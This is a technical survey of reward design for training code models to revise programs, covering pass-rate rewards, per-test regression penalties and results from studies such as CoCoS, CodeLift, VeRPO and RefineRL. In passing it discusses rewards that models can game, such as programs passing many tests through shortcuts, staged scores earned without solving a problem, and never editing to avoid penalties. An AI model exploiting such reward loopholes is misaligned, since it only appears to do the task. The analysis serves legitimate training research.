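Crediting each turn separately discourages rewrites that lower the score before raising it, even when gains and losses have equal weights. The first revision receives −3, and only the second receives the +6 that follows. This protects against deliberate cycles of breaking and fixing answers, but the model can't learn from the later success that the temporary loss was worthwhile.

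A penalty for losing correct answers can also make a model too reluctant to change wrong ones. Abbasloo and Cheng therefore subtract 0.5 from the reward both when the model abandons a right answer and when it keeps a wrong one despite a correct challenge. They argue that penalising only the first would make the model's answers more stable but the model less willing to revise them.

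## Partial credit counted test by test

A pass-rate reward scores a program by the share of its tests that pass. In the ten-test example, the draft passed seven tests, so its pass rate is 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 from each revision's pass rate gives +0.1 for A and B, −0.4 for C and +0.3 for D. Unlike a pass-fail reward, this difference penalizes C for the four tests it broke.

If the four revisions form one group in training, RLOO gives D an advantage of about 0.37, A and B 0.1 each, and C about −0.57. Training therefore makes A more likely, whereas a pass-fail reward would make it less likely. But it also makes B more likely, even though B broke two tests. A and B tie because the reward depends only on the total number of tests passed, so each test B broke is offset by an extra test it fixed.

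Subtracting the draft's score changes these advantages only when a group mixes revisions of different drafts. Without the subtraction, a revision that raises one program's score from 0.2 to 0.5 is rewarded less than a revision that lowers another's from 0.9 to 0.8.

*COBALT* (2026), a method for training models to write code over several turns, compares each program with the best earlier version instead of the latest one. If a program passes seven of ten tests, then five, then nine, the changes from one version to the next are −0.2 and +0.4, which total +0.2. Measured from the best earlier version, the changes are −0.2 and +0.2, so the temporary loss cancels the whole gain. This term has a weight of only 0.1 in *COBALT*, and it still can't distinguish A from B.

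### A penalty for each broken test

Separating them requires counting gains and losses apart. Let G be the number of tests that a revision fixes and L the number that it breaks. A per-test penalty gives the reward

G − λL,

where λ sets the cost of a broken test relative to the value of a fixed one. With λ = 1, this is the change in pass rate multiplied by the number of tests.

| Revision | Tests fixed | Tests broken | Change in pass rate | Reward with λ = 2 |
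|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.1 | +1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | +0.1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | −0.4 | −8 |
| D | 3 | 0 | +0.3 | +3 |

The formula implies a rule for when to edit. Leaving the draft unchanged earns 0, and an edit earns E[G] − λE[L] on average. If each turn gets credit only for its own changes, the model should make an edit only if

E[G] > λE[L],

that is, if the expected number of tests fixed exceeds λ times the expected number broken. With λ = 2, an edit that is certain to fix one test is worth making only if it breaks fewer than half a test on average.

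The rule is a stricter form of the break-even condition for whole answers. Suppose a draft passes a share a of its tests, and a revision fixes each failing test with probability p and breaks each passing one with probability q. Editing pays if

q < p(1 − a)/(λa).

When λ = 1, this is the same as the earlier condition. Doubling λ halves the highest tolerable q. For a draft that passes seven of ten tests, with p = 0.3, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers that limit from about 0.129 to 0.064.

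Tests often break together, and the expected number of broken tests reflects this. An edit with a 5% chance of crashing a program that passes 40 tests breaks two tests on average. With λ = 2, the edit has to fix more than four tests to be worthwhile.

This caution can conflict with the goal of a fully correct program. Suppose an edit to the seven-test draft has a 30% chance of fixing all three failing tests and a 70% chance of fixing none and breaking two. It fixes 0.9 tests on average and breaks 1.4, so its average reward is −0.5 at λ = 1 and −1.9 at λ = 2. The model would earn more by leaving the draft alone, even though the draft is certainly wrong. To make the edit worthwhile, a bonus for passing every test would have to exceed about 1.7 at λ = 1 and 6.3 at λ = 2.

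Published work does not seem to have tested this exact reward on refinement. Masud and colleagues describe rewards for code generation, issue resolution and program repair that use signals such as test results, compilation and similarity to a reference solution, but none subtracts a separate amount for each test that the revision breaks. The available evidence comes from rewards for the total pass rate and from rewards that withhold all credit after any regression.

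### Training small models on the pass rate

In CoCoS, Cho and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to revise short Python programs. They first fine-tuned each model on a large collection of coding problems so that it would write runnable code. They then used reinforcement learning on 374 problems from MBPP. The model wrote a draft, received a fixed message that the draft might contain an error, and wrote a revision. The prompt listed the tests, but the model never saw their results. Both turns shared a return equal to the revision's pass rate minus half the draft's.

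The table compares CoCoS with other ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B, all tested on 500 MBPP problems. Self-Corrector is a separate copy of the model that only revises.

| Training | Drafts right | Revisions right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.0% | 10.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on one- and two-turn examples | 44.2% | 44.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
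| Self-Corrector | 43.8% | 48.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with fixed drafts | 46.4% | 48.6% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| CoCoS | 45.0% | 54.2% | 11.0% | 1.8% |

Self-Corrector and CoCoS repaired almost the same share of programs, but Self-Corrector broke about one in seven of its correct drafts, compared with one in 25 for CoCoS. This is why revision added 9.2 points with CoCoS and 5.0 with Self-Corrector.

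The gain from revision varied widely between models. On MBPP, it was 2.2 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 12.2 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. On HumanEval and ODEX, which Cho and colleagues did not use for training, revision added about 2 to 6 points for each of the three models. CoCoS didn't always score highest. DeepSeek-Coder solved 25.0% of HumanEval problems after CoCoS and 25.6% after training with fixed drafts, a difference of one problem.

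The skill did not depend heavily on the exact wording of the revision message. With five rewordings not used in training, Qwen's second-attempt accuracy on MBPP averaged 52.8%, compared with 54.2% for the original wording. Accuracy also kept rising when Cho and colleagues allowed more than the two turns used in training.

### Pass-fail and pass-rate rewards compared

Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen with a pass-fail score instead of the pass rate. They then counted the individual tests that changed from failing to passing, or from passing to failing, between the two turns.

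| Problems | Reward | Drafts right | Revisions right | Tests fixed | Tests broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Pass-fail | 45.0% | 51.2% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| MBPP | Pass-rate | 45.0% | 54.2% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| HumanEval | Pass-fail | 24.4% | 27.4% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| HumanEval | Pass-rate | 29.3% | 32.3% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| ODEX | Pass-fail | 23.0% | 25.7% | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| ODEX | Pass-rate | 23.0% | 28.9% | 34.2% | 0.0% |

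The pass-rate reward led to fewer broken tests and higher second-attempt accuracy on all three collections. The accuracy gains were about 15 problems on MBPP, 8 on HumanEval and 14 on ODEX. Cho and colleagues report one result per reward for one small model, so the consistent improvement across collections is better evidence than the size of any single gain.

On HumanEval, the pass-rate reward helped by improving the drafts. Revision added 3.0 points under both rewards, and the model trained on the pass rate fixed only half as many failing tests as the model trained on pass-fail. Better drafts leave fewer failing tests to fix, but draft accuracy rose by only about five points, so the model may also have become more cautious.

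The HumanEval results also include losses that a pass-fail score would not show. After training on the pass rate, Qwen turned none of its correct HumanEval programs into wrong ones, yet 3.1% of tests went from passing to failing. Those losses must all have been in programs that were already wrong.

Two of the reported numbers are hard to interpret. The first is the 34.2% of tests fixed on ODEX, where revision made only 5.9% of programs fully correct. The second is Cho and colleagues' statement that the pass-fail reward causes "around 40% of previously passed test cases" to fail, which matches no figure in their table. The pass-rate reward reduced losses by 44% on MBPP and 38% on HumanEval, so they may have meant that it reduced losses by about 40%. Or they may have misplaced a decimal point, since the preceding sentence is about ODEX, where the table gives 3.9%.

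Partial credit makes no difference when all of a program's tests pass or fail together. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, the draft has the right logic for detecting duplicates in a list but gives the function the wrong name, so all three tests fail. The revision corrects the name and all three pass, so a pass-fail reward and a pass-rate reward both go from 0 to 1.

### Projects with many old tests

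In a software project, the code before the agent's change corresponds to the draft. The agent can make fail-to-pass tests pass, and it can break pass-to-pass tests, which are usually far more numerous. With 97 pass-to-pass tests and three fail-to-pass tests, an agent that changes nothing has a pass rate of 0.97, and a perfect patch adds only 0.03.

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this imbalance by comparing patches with the original code. The average penalty for a net loss was 3.71 times the average reward for a net gain. The pass rate gives every test the same weight, so patches with a net loss must have broken more tests, on average, than successful ones fixed. One mistake can make a whole module fail, whereas only a few tests may cover the requested change.

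When Xu and colleagues trained an agent on the plain pass rate, its performance fell below the starting level and didn't recover, so they stopped the run. Near the end of the run, 58.3% of the positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. They conclude that the reward made the agent too conservative. If λ = 1 already has this effect, λ = 2 would presumably strengthen it.

One remedy is to score the two kinds of test separately. Xu and colleagues tried the harmonic mean of the two pass rates, which is zero if either rate is zero, so an agent that fixes nothing gets no reward. Training no longer collapsed, but the final agent solved 34.5% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as the 34.6% solved by an agent trained with a pass-fail reward.

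Their own method, CodeLift, works out new weights for every group of patches. It merges tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches, and it merges patches with identical results. For each group of tests g, let d_g be the share of distinct patch results that fail it. The weight is

w_g = d_g / Σ d_h,

where the sum covers all groups of tests. A patch earns the weights of the groups it passes. Tests that every patch passes have no weight. If one patch breaks such a test while others keep it, the test gains weight and the patch that broke it falls behind. Under these weights, the average net loss cost 1.08 times as much as the average net gain earned.

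Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two patches for pandas, a Python library for data analysis. To resolve the issue, a patch had to add warnings when a program used any of three internal classes and remove those classes from a public list, without breaking an existing function. The first patch added the warnings, which satisfied three tests, but left the list wrong and broke the function. The second patch corrected the list and kept the function working, but added no warnings. Both patches passed four other tests.

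The first patch passed seven of nine tests and the second passed six, so the patch that broke something has the higher pass rate. CodeLift counts the three warning tests as one and scores the first patch 0.375 and the second 0.625. A per-test penalty with λ = 2 would have tied them, because the first patch gained three tests and lost one while the second gained one and lost none. Raising the penalty for a broken test doesn't solve the separate problem that some behaviours have more tests than others.

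CodeLift also scores the code during a run, normally after the agent has run tests of its own. In one run on NumPy, a library for numerical computing, the agent made a small fix that passed all eight hidden tests, then rewrote the same line and made five of them fail. A reward based on the final code alone gives both steps an advantage of about −0.52. When the intermediate code is also scored, the fix gets +0.14 and the rewrite still gets −0.52.

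This finer credit can still penalise good work. In another run, the agent added a necessary check but forgot to import a name that the check used, which broke tests until it added the import in the next step. CodeLift gave the whole first step an advantage of −0.86, even though the check remained in the correct final patch.

The full method solved 38.3% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 35.8% without the intermediate scores. Late in training, its agent's pass rate also dropped less often during a run. That may be partly because test results changed less often overall. In the recorded runs, they changed partway through about a fifth as often as they did without intermediate scores.

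### No credit after any regression

Other developers design rewards so that passing new tests cannot make up for failing old ones. *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (2021) reserved one of its rewards for patches that passed every test in an automatically generated regression suite. More recent designs combine such a condition with partial credit.

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, train a model in two rounds of repair. In the first, the model sees its program and one failing test. It earns 1 if it fixes that test and breaks no test that passed before, and 0 otherwise. In the second round, a revision that breaks any previously passing test earns 0. Any other revision earns

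min(1, 0.1G) + [1 if every hidden test passes],

where G counts newly passing hidden tests. If the ten tests in the earlier example were the hidden tests, A would earn 0.1, D would earn 1.3, and B and C would both earn 0. The reward therefore ranks A above B, but no longer distinguishes B's two broken tests from C's four.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) applies a similar rule to whole projects. The reward is the share of requested checks that pass, but it drops to zero if the agent breaks even one pass-to-pass test, meaning a test that passed before its changes. An agent that passes three of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 pass-to-pass tests earns 0. Mehta and colleagues argue that this leaves "no exchange rate between new and existing behavior" for a model to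 exploit.

These rewards resemble a per-test penalty with a very large λ, but they create a different incentive. With a very large λ, a revision that breaks a test earns much less than no revision. Under Mehta and colleagues' rule, both earn 0, so an agent that has met no requirements loses nothing by trying a risky edit. The same is true in Tang and colleagues' rounds when a program still fails a test it was supposed to pass.

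An agent becomes more cautious as it makes progress. Suppose it has earned a score s so far and is considering an edit that would add δ but has a probability π of breaking an older test that it can't repair. The edit pays if

(1 − π)(s + δ) > s, or π < δ/(s + δ).

When an answer meets three of 12 requirements, an edit that would meet one more is worth making if the risk of losing all credit is no more than 25%. When it meets 11, the limit is about 8%.

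Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks, 1,000 of which had pass-to-pass tests. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on six benchmarks. One task was to stop a website's layout from shifting as it loaded, without losing any visible elements. Before training, the model stopped the shifting in part by deleting two components. After training, it first listed what had to remain and then kept both components.

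That example fits the reward, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rule about regressions. Mehta and colleagues report no training run without the rule and no overall regression rate after training. Regressions were also a minority of the original model's failures, since 84% of its failed runs on DeepSWE, a benchmark unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name, still passed every older test. Tang and colleagues' model solved 34.7% of problems on average, compared with 13.4% for the original, but the 34.7% comes from a system that may call the model 20 times per problem. None of their six ablations removes the penalty for regressions.

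Like a pass-fail reward, a rule this strict is vulnerable to faulty tests. Tang and colleagues tried a related rule, requiring the second-round revision to pass a test that the model had written. Average accuracy fell from 34.7% to 31.1%. Of the model-written tests they could check, 24% on one benchmark and 29% on another had the wrong expected output.

### Partial credit only for failed runs

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, Kuaishou, July 2026) describes a reward that separates full success from partial progress. A coding agent receives the main score only if it passes all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. If it fails, it can still earn smaller rewards for finding the relevant files and for passing some tests of either kind. Other terms penalise faults such as badly formed commands and leftover debugging files.

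The report doesn't give the numerical weights, and it describes partial credit in two ways. In the main text, a run gets positive feedback for passing "any subset of test cases", but in a table of the reward's components, it gets partial credit only if it makes progress "without introducing regressions". A patch that passes two of three new tests but breaks one of 300 old ones would earn some credit under the first description and none under the second.

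The first description also leaves open how to combine the two kinds of test. If the agent earned the share of all tests passed, an agent that changed nothing in a project with 300 old tests and three new ones would earn 99% of the available partial credit. Scoring old and new tests separately would reduce that problem.

A second model reads the whole run and checks it against a list of good practices. One item penalises agents that test only the behaviour they changed, without running broader regression tests. The penalty applies whether or not the final patch broke anything. The trained agent solved 65.2% of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, second to Claude Opus 4.8 among the five models compared. However, the report has no experiment that removes the partial credit or changes its weights.

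Errors in the checking software can also distort such rewards. The team's system settings were initially wrong, which corrupted the test results of 6% to 7% of samples. Fixing the settings brought this below 1% and, together with other repairs to the training environment, made training collapses about ten times rarer.

### Lines of code and items on a rubric

A reward can also discourage damage by penalising unnecessary edits. *PreciseCoder* (2026) measures precision, the share of edited lines that contribute to the repair, and recall, the share of necessary repairs that the model made. With a reward for tests alone, Qwen3.5-4B solved 55.1% of tasks but edited an average of 13.8 lines with 30% precision. Rewarding precision, either alone or alongside tests, cut the average to about 2.5 lines and raised precision to about 70%. These models passed 3% to 5% fewer tasks than one rewarded for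 tests, precision and recall together. Like a large λ, too strong a penalty for unnecessary changes also discourages useful ones.

Long written answers could use the same method as code, with a rubric (a list of criteria) in place of the tests. The KwaiKAT Team uses a reward of this form to train the model that judges its agents' runs. If a run breaks any rules, the judge earns the share of those violations that it finds, minus λ for each false report. However, this reward trains a model to report violations rather than to revise answers.

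Penalties for each lost criterion seem to be rare or absent in published work on revision. The nearest example is *Writer-R1* (2026), which uses rubric feedback to revise drafts from six writing models after training. Each draft is revised until its total score reaches 0.9 out of 1, which took the models between 0.68 and 2.45 revisions on average. With ten equally weighted criteria, a draft that meets eight could reach 0.9 by meeting the other two and losing one, and the total score would not show the loss.

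A separate penalty would catch that loss, but it would also magnify the judge's errors. Suppose a text meets 16 of 20 criteria, and the judge changes its verdict on each criterion 5% of the time when it rereads the same text. The second reading would show, on average, 0.8 lost criteria and 0.2 gained ones. With λ = 2, a revision that changed nothing would receive an average reward of −1.4. Test results rarely vary this much between runs, so per-test penalties are easier to use for code than for writing.

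## Whether partial credit leads to fully correct answers

A pass-rate reward can lead a model to fully correct programs only if programs that pass more tests also tend to be closer to passing all of them. Li and colleagues compared pass-fail and pass-rate rewards directly and found that this is often not true.

### Two rewards with everything else equal

Li and colleagues trained three models on 3,521 programming problems from two public collections and tested them on 403 newer ones. Each run made 768 updates, and each update used 64 problems with 16 programs per problem. The runs in each pair differed only in their reward. They trained all three models with GRPO and also trained the main one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with RLOO.

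The table gives the share of test problems each model solved in one try and the share it solved at least once in 16 tries.

| Model and algorithm | Pass-fail, one try | Pass-rate, one try | Pass-fail, 16 tries | Pass-rate, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
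| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With one try, models trained with the two rewards score within 0.3 points of each other, except on Qwen3-4B, where pass-fail is 2.2 points ahead. With 16 tries, pass-fail is ahead in all four comparisons, by about seven to nine problems. Li and colleagues report one result per setting and used the same training settings for both rewards, so tuning each reward separately might change these small differences. The main model learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. On 97% of the training problems, either both versions found a correct program or neither did.

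The pass-rate reward sped up early learning under GRPO, but most of this speedup disappeared under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO magnifies small differences between partly correct programs when it divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if three programs pass 50% of the tests and a fourth passes 60%, GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of about 1.73, as much as it gives a single right answer among three wrong ones, while RLOO gives it 0.1.

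Li and colleagues also tried two variants on the main model with GRPO. With more weight on harder tests, the model scored 40.4% in one try and 55.3% in 16. With the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and a pass-fail reward for the rest, it scored 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as with a pass-fail reward throughout.

### Why more passing tests can mean less progress

Li and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the two rewards were nearly identical because most programs passed either all their tests or none. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups were partly correct. The pass-rate reward gave the model much more to learn from, so they examined what the model learned from its updates.

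They took an early version of the main model from a pass-rate run and selected 392 problems on which all 16 of its programs failed at least one test. For each problem, they obtained a correct program y\* from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then made one small update based on the 16 failed programs and measured the change in the log-probability of y\*. For a small step size η, the change is approximately

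η Σ Aᵢ [∇ log π(yᵢ) · ∇ log π(y\*)],

where Aᵢ is the advantage of the failed program yᵢ. The product in brackets is large when making yᵢ more likely also makes the correct program more likely. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the terms cancel if this product is the same for all 16 programs. The update brings the model closer to y\* only if the programs with higher pass rates also tend to have larger products.

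The partial-credit update barely changed the measured likelihood of the correct program, y\*. Partial credit should have its greatest advantage in these 392 groups, because a pass-fail reward would have produced no update for them. When Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct program to each group, the same kind of update made y\* clearly more likely. However, the test follows only one correct program per problem, so it could miss progress towards a different solution.

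To find out why the updates cancelled out, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. Some were nearly correct and needed only a small fix. Others were dead ends that used a different main algorithm from the correct program, ran too slowly or relied on shortcuts that happened to pass many tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds of program. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best dead end passed more tests than the best nearly correct program.

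In the other 63.5% of problems, the best nearly correct program passed at least as many tests as the best dead end. The pass rate is therefore a noisy but somewhat useful measure of progress. The share of problems in which the best dead end passed more tests stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% when the judge was given other instructions or GPT-5.4 was the judge. The judge may have classed some promising programs as dead ends because they used a different algorithm from the reference solution.

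One of the problems asks for a grid in which each number is replaced by the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program multiplies the whole grid into one very large integer and then divides it by each number. It passes 84% of the tests before it exceeds the time limit. Another program is closer to the reference solution but has a logical error and passes fewer tests. The brute-force program therefore gets the higher pass-rate reward, even though the other program needs only a correction rather than a different method.

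In 57.4% of the 392 problems, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while a nearly correct program had a negative one. Training then makes the dead end more likely and the nearly correct program less likely. The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge and its instructions, and the lowest estimate was 21.5%.

### When the model never succeeds

Partial credit may matter more on problems that a model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. In one family of puzzles, the model must use an invented language to write a program that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 tries at each.

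With a pass-fail reward, the model made no progress. With a pass-rate reward, it passed more tests at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct. Sun and colleagues then started with the pass-rate reward and switched to the pass-fail reward. Fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct for about 450 steps, and then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

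All three runs used the same model and puzzles, so this is good evidence that partial credit can help a model learn a task it otherwise couldn't. The result is also consistent with Li and colleagues' view that the pass rate alone is a poor final goal. Each training step produced 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.01% would yield about 35 correct programs in 450 steps. Because all the puzzles in the family are similar, a strategy that solves one can help with the rest.

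Li and colleagues' version of this warm-up probably made no difference because a pass-fail reward had many successes to reinforce. With either reward, their model found a correct program for about 77% of the training problems. Sun and colleagues also tried a 100-step warm-up on a family of puzzles that the model could occasionally solve. The warm-up made learning faster and steadier, similar to the early gain Li and colleagues saw with GRPO.

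A warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of robot puzzles, the pass rate rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, also found that methods with denser rewards didn't help on a graph-search task that the model had never solved, but adding easier examples did. Sun and colleagues had similar success when they trained on easier puzzles first, but only if those puzzles required a related skill. Matching colour patterns prepared the model for the robot puzzles, but treating the colours as binary numbers did not.

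*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives a program credit even before it passes its first test. A program earns 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that prints one irrelevant word therefore earns 0.6, while one that passes half the tests earns 0.8. This is meant to distinguish a program that only lacks a print statement from one that can't run, but a model can earn most of the credit without solving the problem.

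The experiment is too small to show whether the staged score works. Sijwali and Saha tested each version of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 problems. The best version wrote code with valid syntax for 12 problems, up from 9 before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one problem. They also didn't train a model with a pass-fail reward for comparison.

The reported scores also don't match the formula. The total reward is 0.6 times the staged score plus 0.4 times a security score, and every program got full marks for security. If 60% of programs have valid syntax, the average total must be at least 0.47, but Sijwali and Saha report 0.41.

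Partial credit is also used to train agents. In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Their reward is the share of tests passed, plus 0.2 for passing all of them. With ten tests, each of the first nine passed adds 0.1 and the tenth adds 0.3.

This reward increased the share of tasks with useful differences in reward from 49% to 86%. Shen and colleagues don't report whether the final agent was better than one trained on a pass-fail reward. More differences in reward don't guarantee better programs, as Li and colleagues' results show. Partial credit within a single answer has had no clear success in mathematics either. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found that scoring the individual steps of a solution had an unclear effect at a low weight and did harm at a high one.

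### Giving some tests more weight

Another approach is to make partial credit a better measure of progress. *MiMo* (2025), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, borrows the idea of subtasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics. The developers had several models attempt each problem and sorted the tests into difficulty levels by how often the models' programs passed them. In the soft version of the reward, a program earns an equal share of a level's score for each test it passes at that level. In the strict version, a program earns a level's score only if it passes every test at that level and all easier levels.

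Suppose a problem has six easy tests, three medium ones and one hard one, and each level is worth a third of the reward. A program that passes all the easy tests and two medium ones has a pass rate of 0.8. It earns about 0.56 under the soft reward and 0.33 under the strict reward. If a revision then breaks one easy test, the strict reward falls to zero, while the soft reward falls only to 0.5.

*MiMo* compares both versions against training without the difficulty levels, but only in a graph. The trained model's benchmark scores reflect the whole training recipe, including mathematics, so they can't be used to determine how much the test weights contributed. Li and colleagues tried a weighting that resembles the soft version, so their negative result doesn't rule out a benefit from the strict version. They also caution that their weighting may differ from the original because some details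 of *MiMo* are not public.

*Beyond Binary* argues that weighting by difficulty isn't enough, because easy tests can still outweigh hard ones by sheer number. For 53% of its training problems, Qwen3-8B already passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times out of five. The method it proposes, VeRPO, gives test j the weight

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / (Nⱼ + δ),

where ρⱼ is the share of programs in the group that pass the test. Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass share, α sets how strongly the reward favours hard tests, and δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable.

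In an example from *Beyond Binary*, a problem has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and ten hard tests, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, for a pass rate of 0.82. Program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones, for a pass rate of 0.50. A still scores higher when tests are weighted by difficulty alone, with 13.5 to B's 10.9, but B scores higher under VeRPO's weights, with 0.41 to A's 0.14.

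The experiments trained Qwen3-8B to revise programs in up to four turns. The table shows the share of problems solved on two of the harder benchmarks. The first row uses the ordinary pass-fail method, and the last four rows use VeRPO's own pass-fail reward, which is smaller when the model solves the problem later.

| Pass-fail reward | Credit for tests at each turn | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
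| Ordinary | None | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| None | Pass rate | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| None | VeRPO's weights | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's | None | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| VeRPO's | Pass rate | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| VeRPO's | Difficulty weights only | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| VeRPO's | VeRPO's weights | 33.1% | 40.4% |

The plain pass rate on its own did worse than the ordinary pass-fail reward on both benchmarks. VeRPO's full method beat the ordinary reward by 8.8 points on Codeforces, but about three of those points came from changes unrelated to partial credit. Compared with VeRPO's own pass-fail reward, which is a fairer baseline, adding the plain pass rate gained 1.1 points on Codeforces, and adding the pass rate with VeRPO's weights instead gained 5.8.

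Difficulty weights without the correction for similar tests added almost nothing, which agrees with Li and colleagues. The gain from VeRPO's weights suggests that partial credit can improve final performance, at least when it supplements a reward for passing every test. However, the evidence for the weights' separate effect comes from one model, and the gain on LiveCodeBench was smaller.

### From new programs to revisions

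Li and colleagues scored single programs that the model wrote from scratch. Their results are relevant to whether the pass rate measures progress, but don't directly test whether rewarding it preserves the correct parts of a draft. This may explain why Li and colleagues found no reliable gain, while Cho and colleagues got better second attempts from a pass-rate reward than from a pass-fail one.

A draft and its revision usually share much of their code. If the revision passes fewer tests, it has probably introduced a mistake, whereas two programs written separately may have different pass rates because they use different algorithms. The pass rate may therefore be a better guide for comparing versions of the same program than for comparing separate programs. No experiment here tests that explanation directly.

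The difference between one turn and several can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *Beyond Binary* also revised their programs and still did worse with the pass rate alone. The number of tests may also matter. Cho and colleagues trained on MBPP problems, which typically have three tests, while the training problems in *Beyond Binary* have 104 on average. With only three tests, a large block of easy ones can't dominate the score. Cho and colleagues also started from a much weaker model, which had fewer full successes to learn from.

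In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for partial credit in revision. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 on a mix of new problems and revisions of its own earlier programs, including some that were already correct. To compute the reward, they ran the tests in a fixed order and counted how many the program passed before its first failure. For a count of k out of T tests, the linear reward is k/T and the squared reward is (k/T)².

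With the same training data, the pass-fail model solved 55.4% of LiveCodeBench problems in a single attempt, compared with 59.9% for the linear reward and 61.6% for the squared reward. When the models could revise their programs over up to 16 rounds, these scores rose to 61.4%, 65.1% and 67.8%. The pass-fail model's single-attempt score was 55.2% before training, so the gap may be due as much to a pass-fail run that learned little as to the strength of partial credit.

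This reward can also penalize a regression much more than an ordinary pass rate does. Suppose a draft passes the first seven of ten tests and fails the last three. A revision fixes those three but breaks the second test. The pass rate rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but the linear reward falls from 0.7 to 0.1 because the program now passes only one test before its first failure. If the revision had instead fixed the eighth and ninth tests and broken nothing, both scores would have risen to 0.9.

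The penalty depends on the order of the tests, so breaking the seventh test lowers the reward much less than breaking the second. Fu and colleagues found that their final model turned a correct program into a wrong one in only 0.53% of revision rounds. They report this rate only for models trained with the squared reward, so there is no baseline for judging whether the reward reduced regressions. Of the studies discussed here that directly compare partial credit with pass-fail scoring, only Cho and colleagues' counted broken tests under both rewards.

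Even if partial credit protects passing tests, the program that passes them may not be worth keeping. Suppose the draft is the brute-force grid program, which passes 84% of its tests, and a revision switches to the efficient method, but a mistake lowers its pass rate to 30%. A change reward gives the revision −0.54, although the revision may be much closer to a correct program.

VeRPO's weights, by contrast, can reward a revision that breaks many easy tests to pass a few hard ones. If Program A were a draft and Program B its revision, the revision would break at least 40 easy tests and pass five hard ones, and its score would be nearly triple the draft's. That is reasonable if B uses the right method and the model can quickly fix the easy tests it broke. If the model runs out of turns before then, the user gets a program that fails 50 of the 100 easy tests.

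## Teaching a model when to leave an answer alone

If a reward penalises regressions heavily enough, the best strategy is never to edit. A model that copies every draft breaks no right answers but fixes no wrong ones, and one of the models that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned ended up this way on 500 problems. Judged only by its right-to-wrong rate, it would have looked like a perfect reviser. The wrong-to-right rate alone can also mislead, because a model that rewrites everything may fix many wrong answers while breaking even more right ones. A fair comparison of two rewards therefore needs both rates.

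### How sure a model has to be

Suppose a model believes that its draft is right with probability b. If a regression costs λ times what a repair earns, the earlier break-even condition means that the model should edit only if

b < p/(p + λq).

If p = 0.3, q = 0.05 and λ = 1, a model should edit whenever b is below about 0.86. Raising λ to 10 lowers this limit to 0.375, and raising λ to 100 lowers it to about 0.06.

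A model that can't tell its right drafts from its wrong ones has the same b for all of them, equal to its draft accuracy. If half its drafts are right and λ = 10, it should never edit. Changing λ can switch this model from editing nothing to editing everything, but it can't make the model edit the right drafts less often than the wrong ones.

To decide when to leave an answer alone, the model has to judge its own work. Suppose it flags a share w of its wrong drafts and a share f of its right ones, and revises only the flagged drafts. Let p be the share of wrong drafts it would repair, and q the share of right drafts it would break, if it revised everything. If revision works equally well on flagged and unflagged drafts, the overall repair rate is wp and the overall regression rate is fq. Flagging at random makes f equal to w, so both rates shrink by the same proportion. The model gets more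 repairs per regression than it would by revising everything only if it flags wrong drafts more often than right ones.

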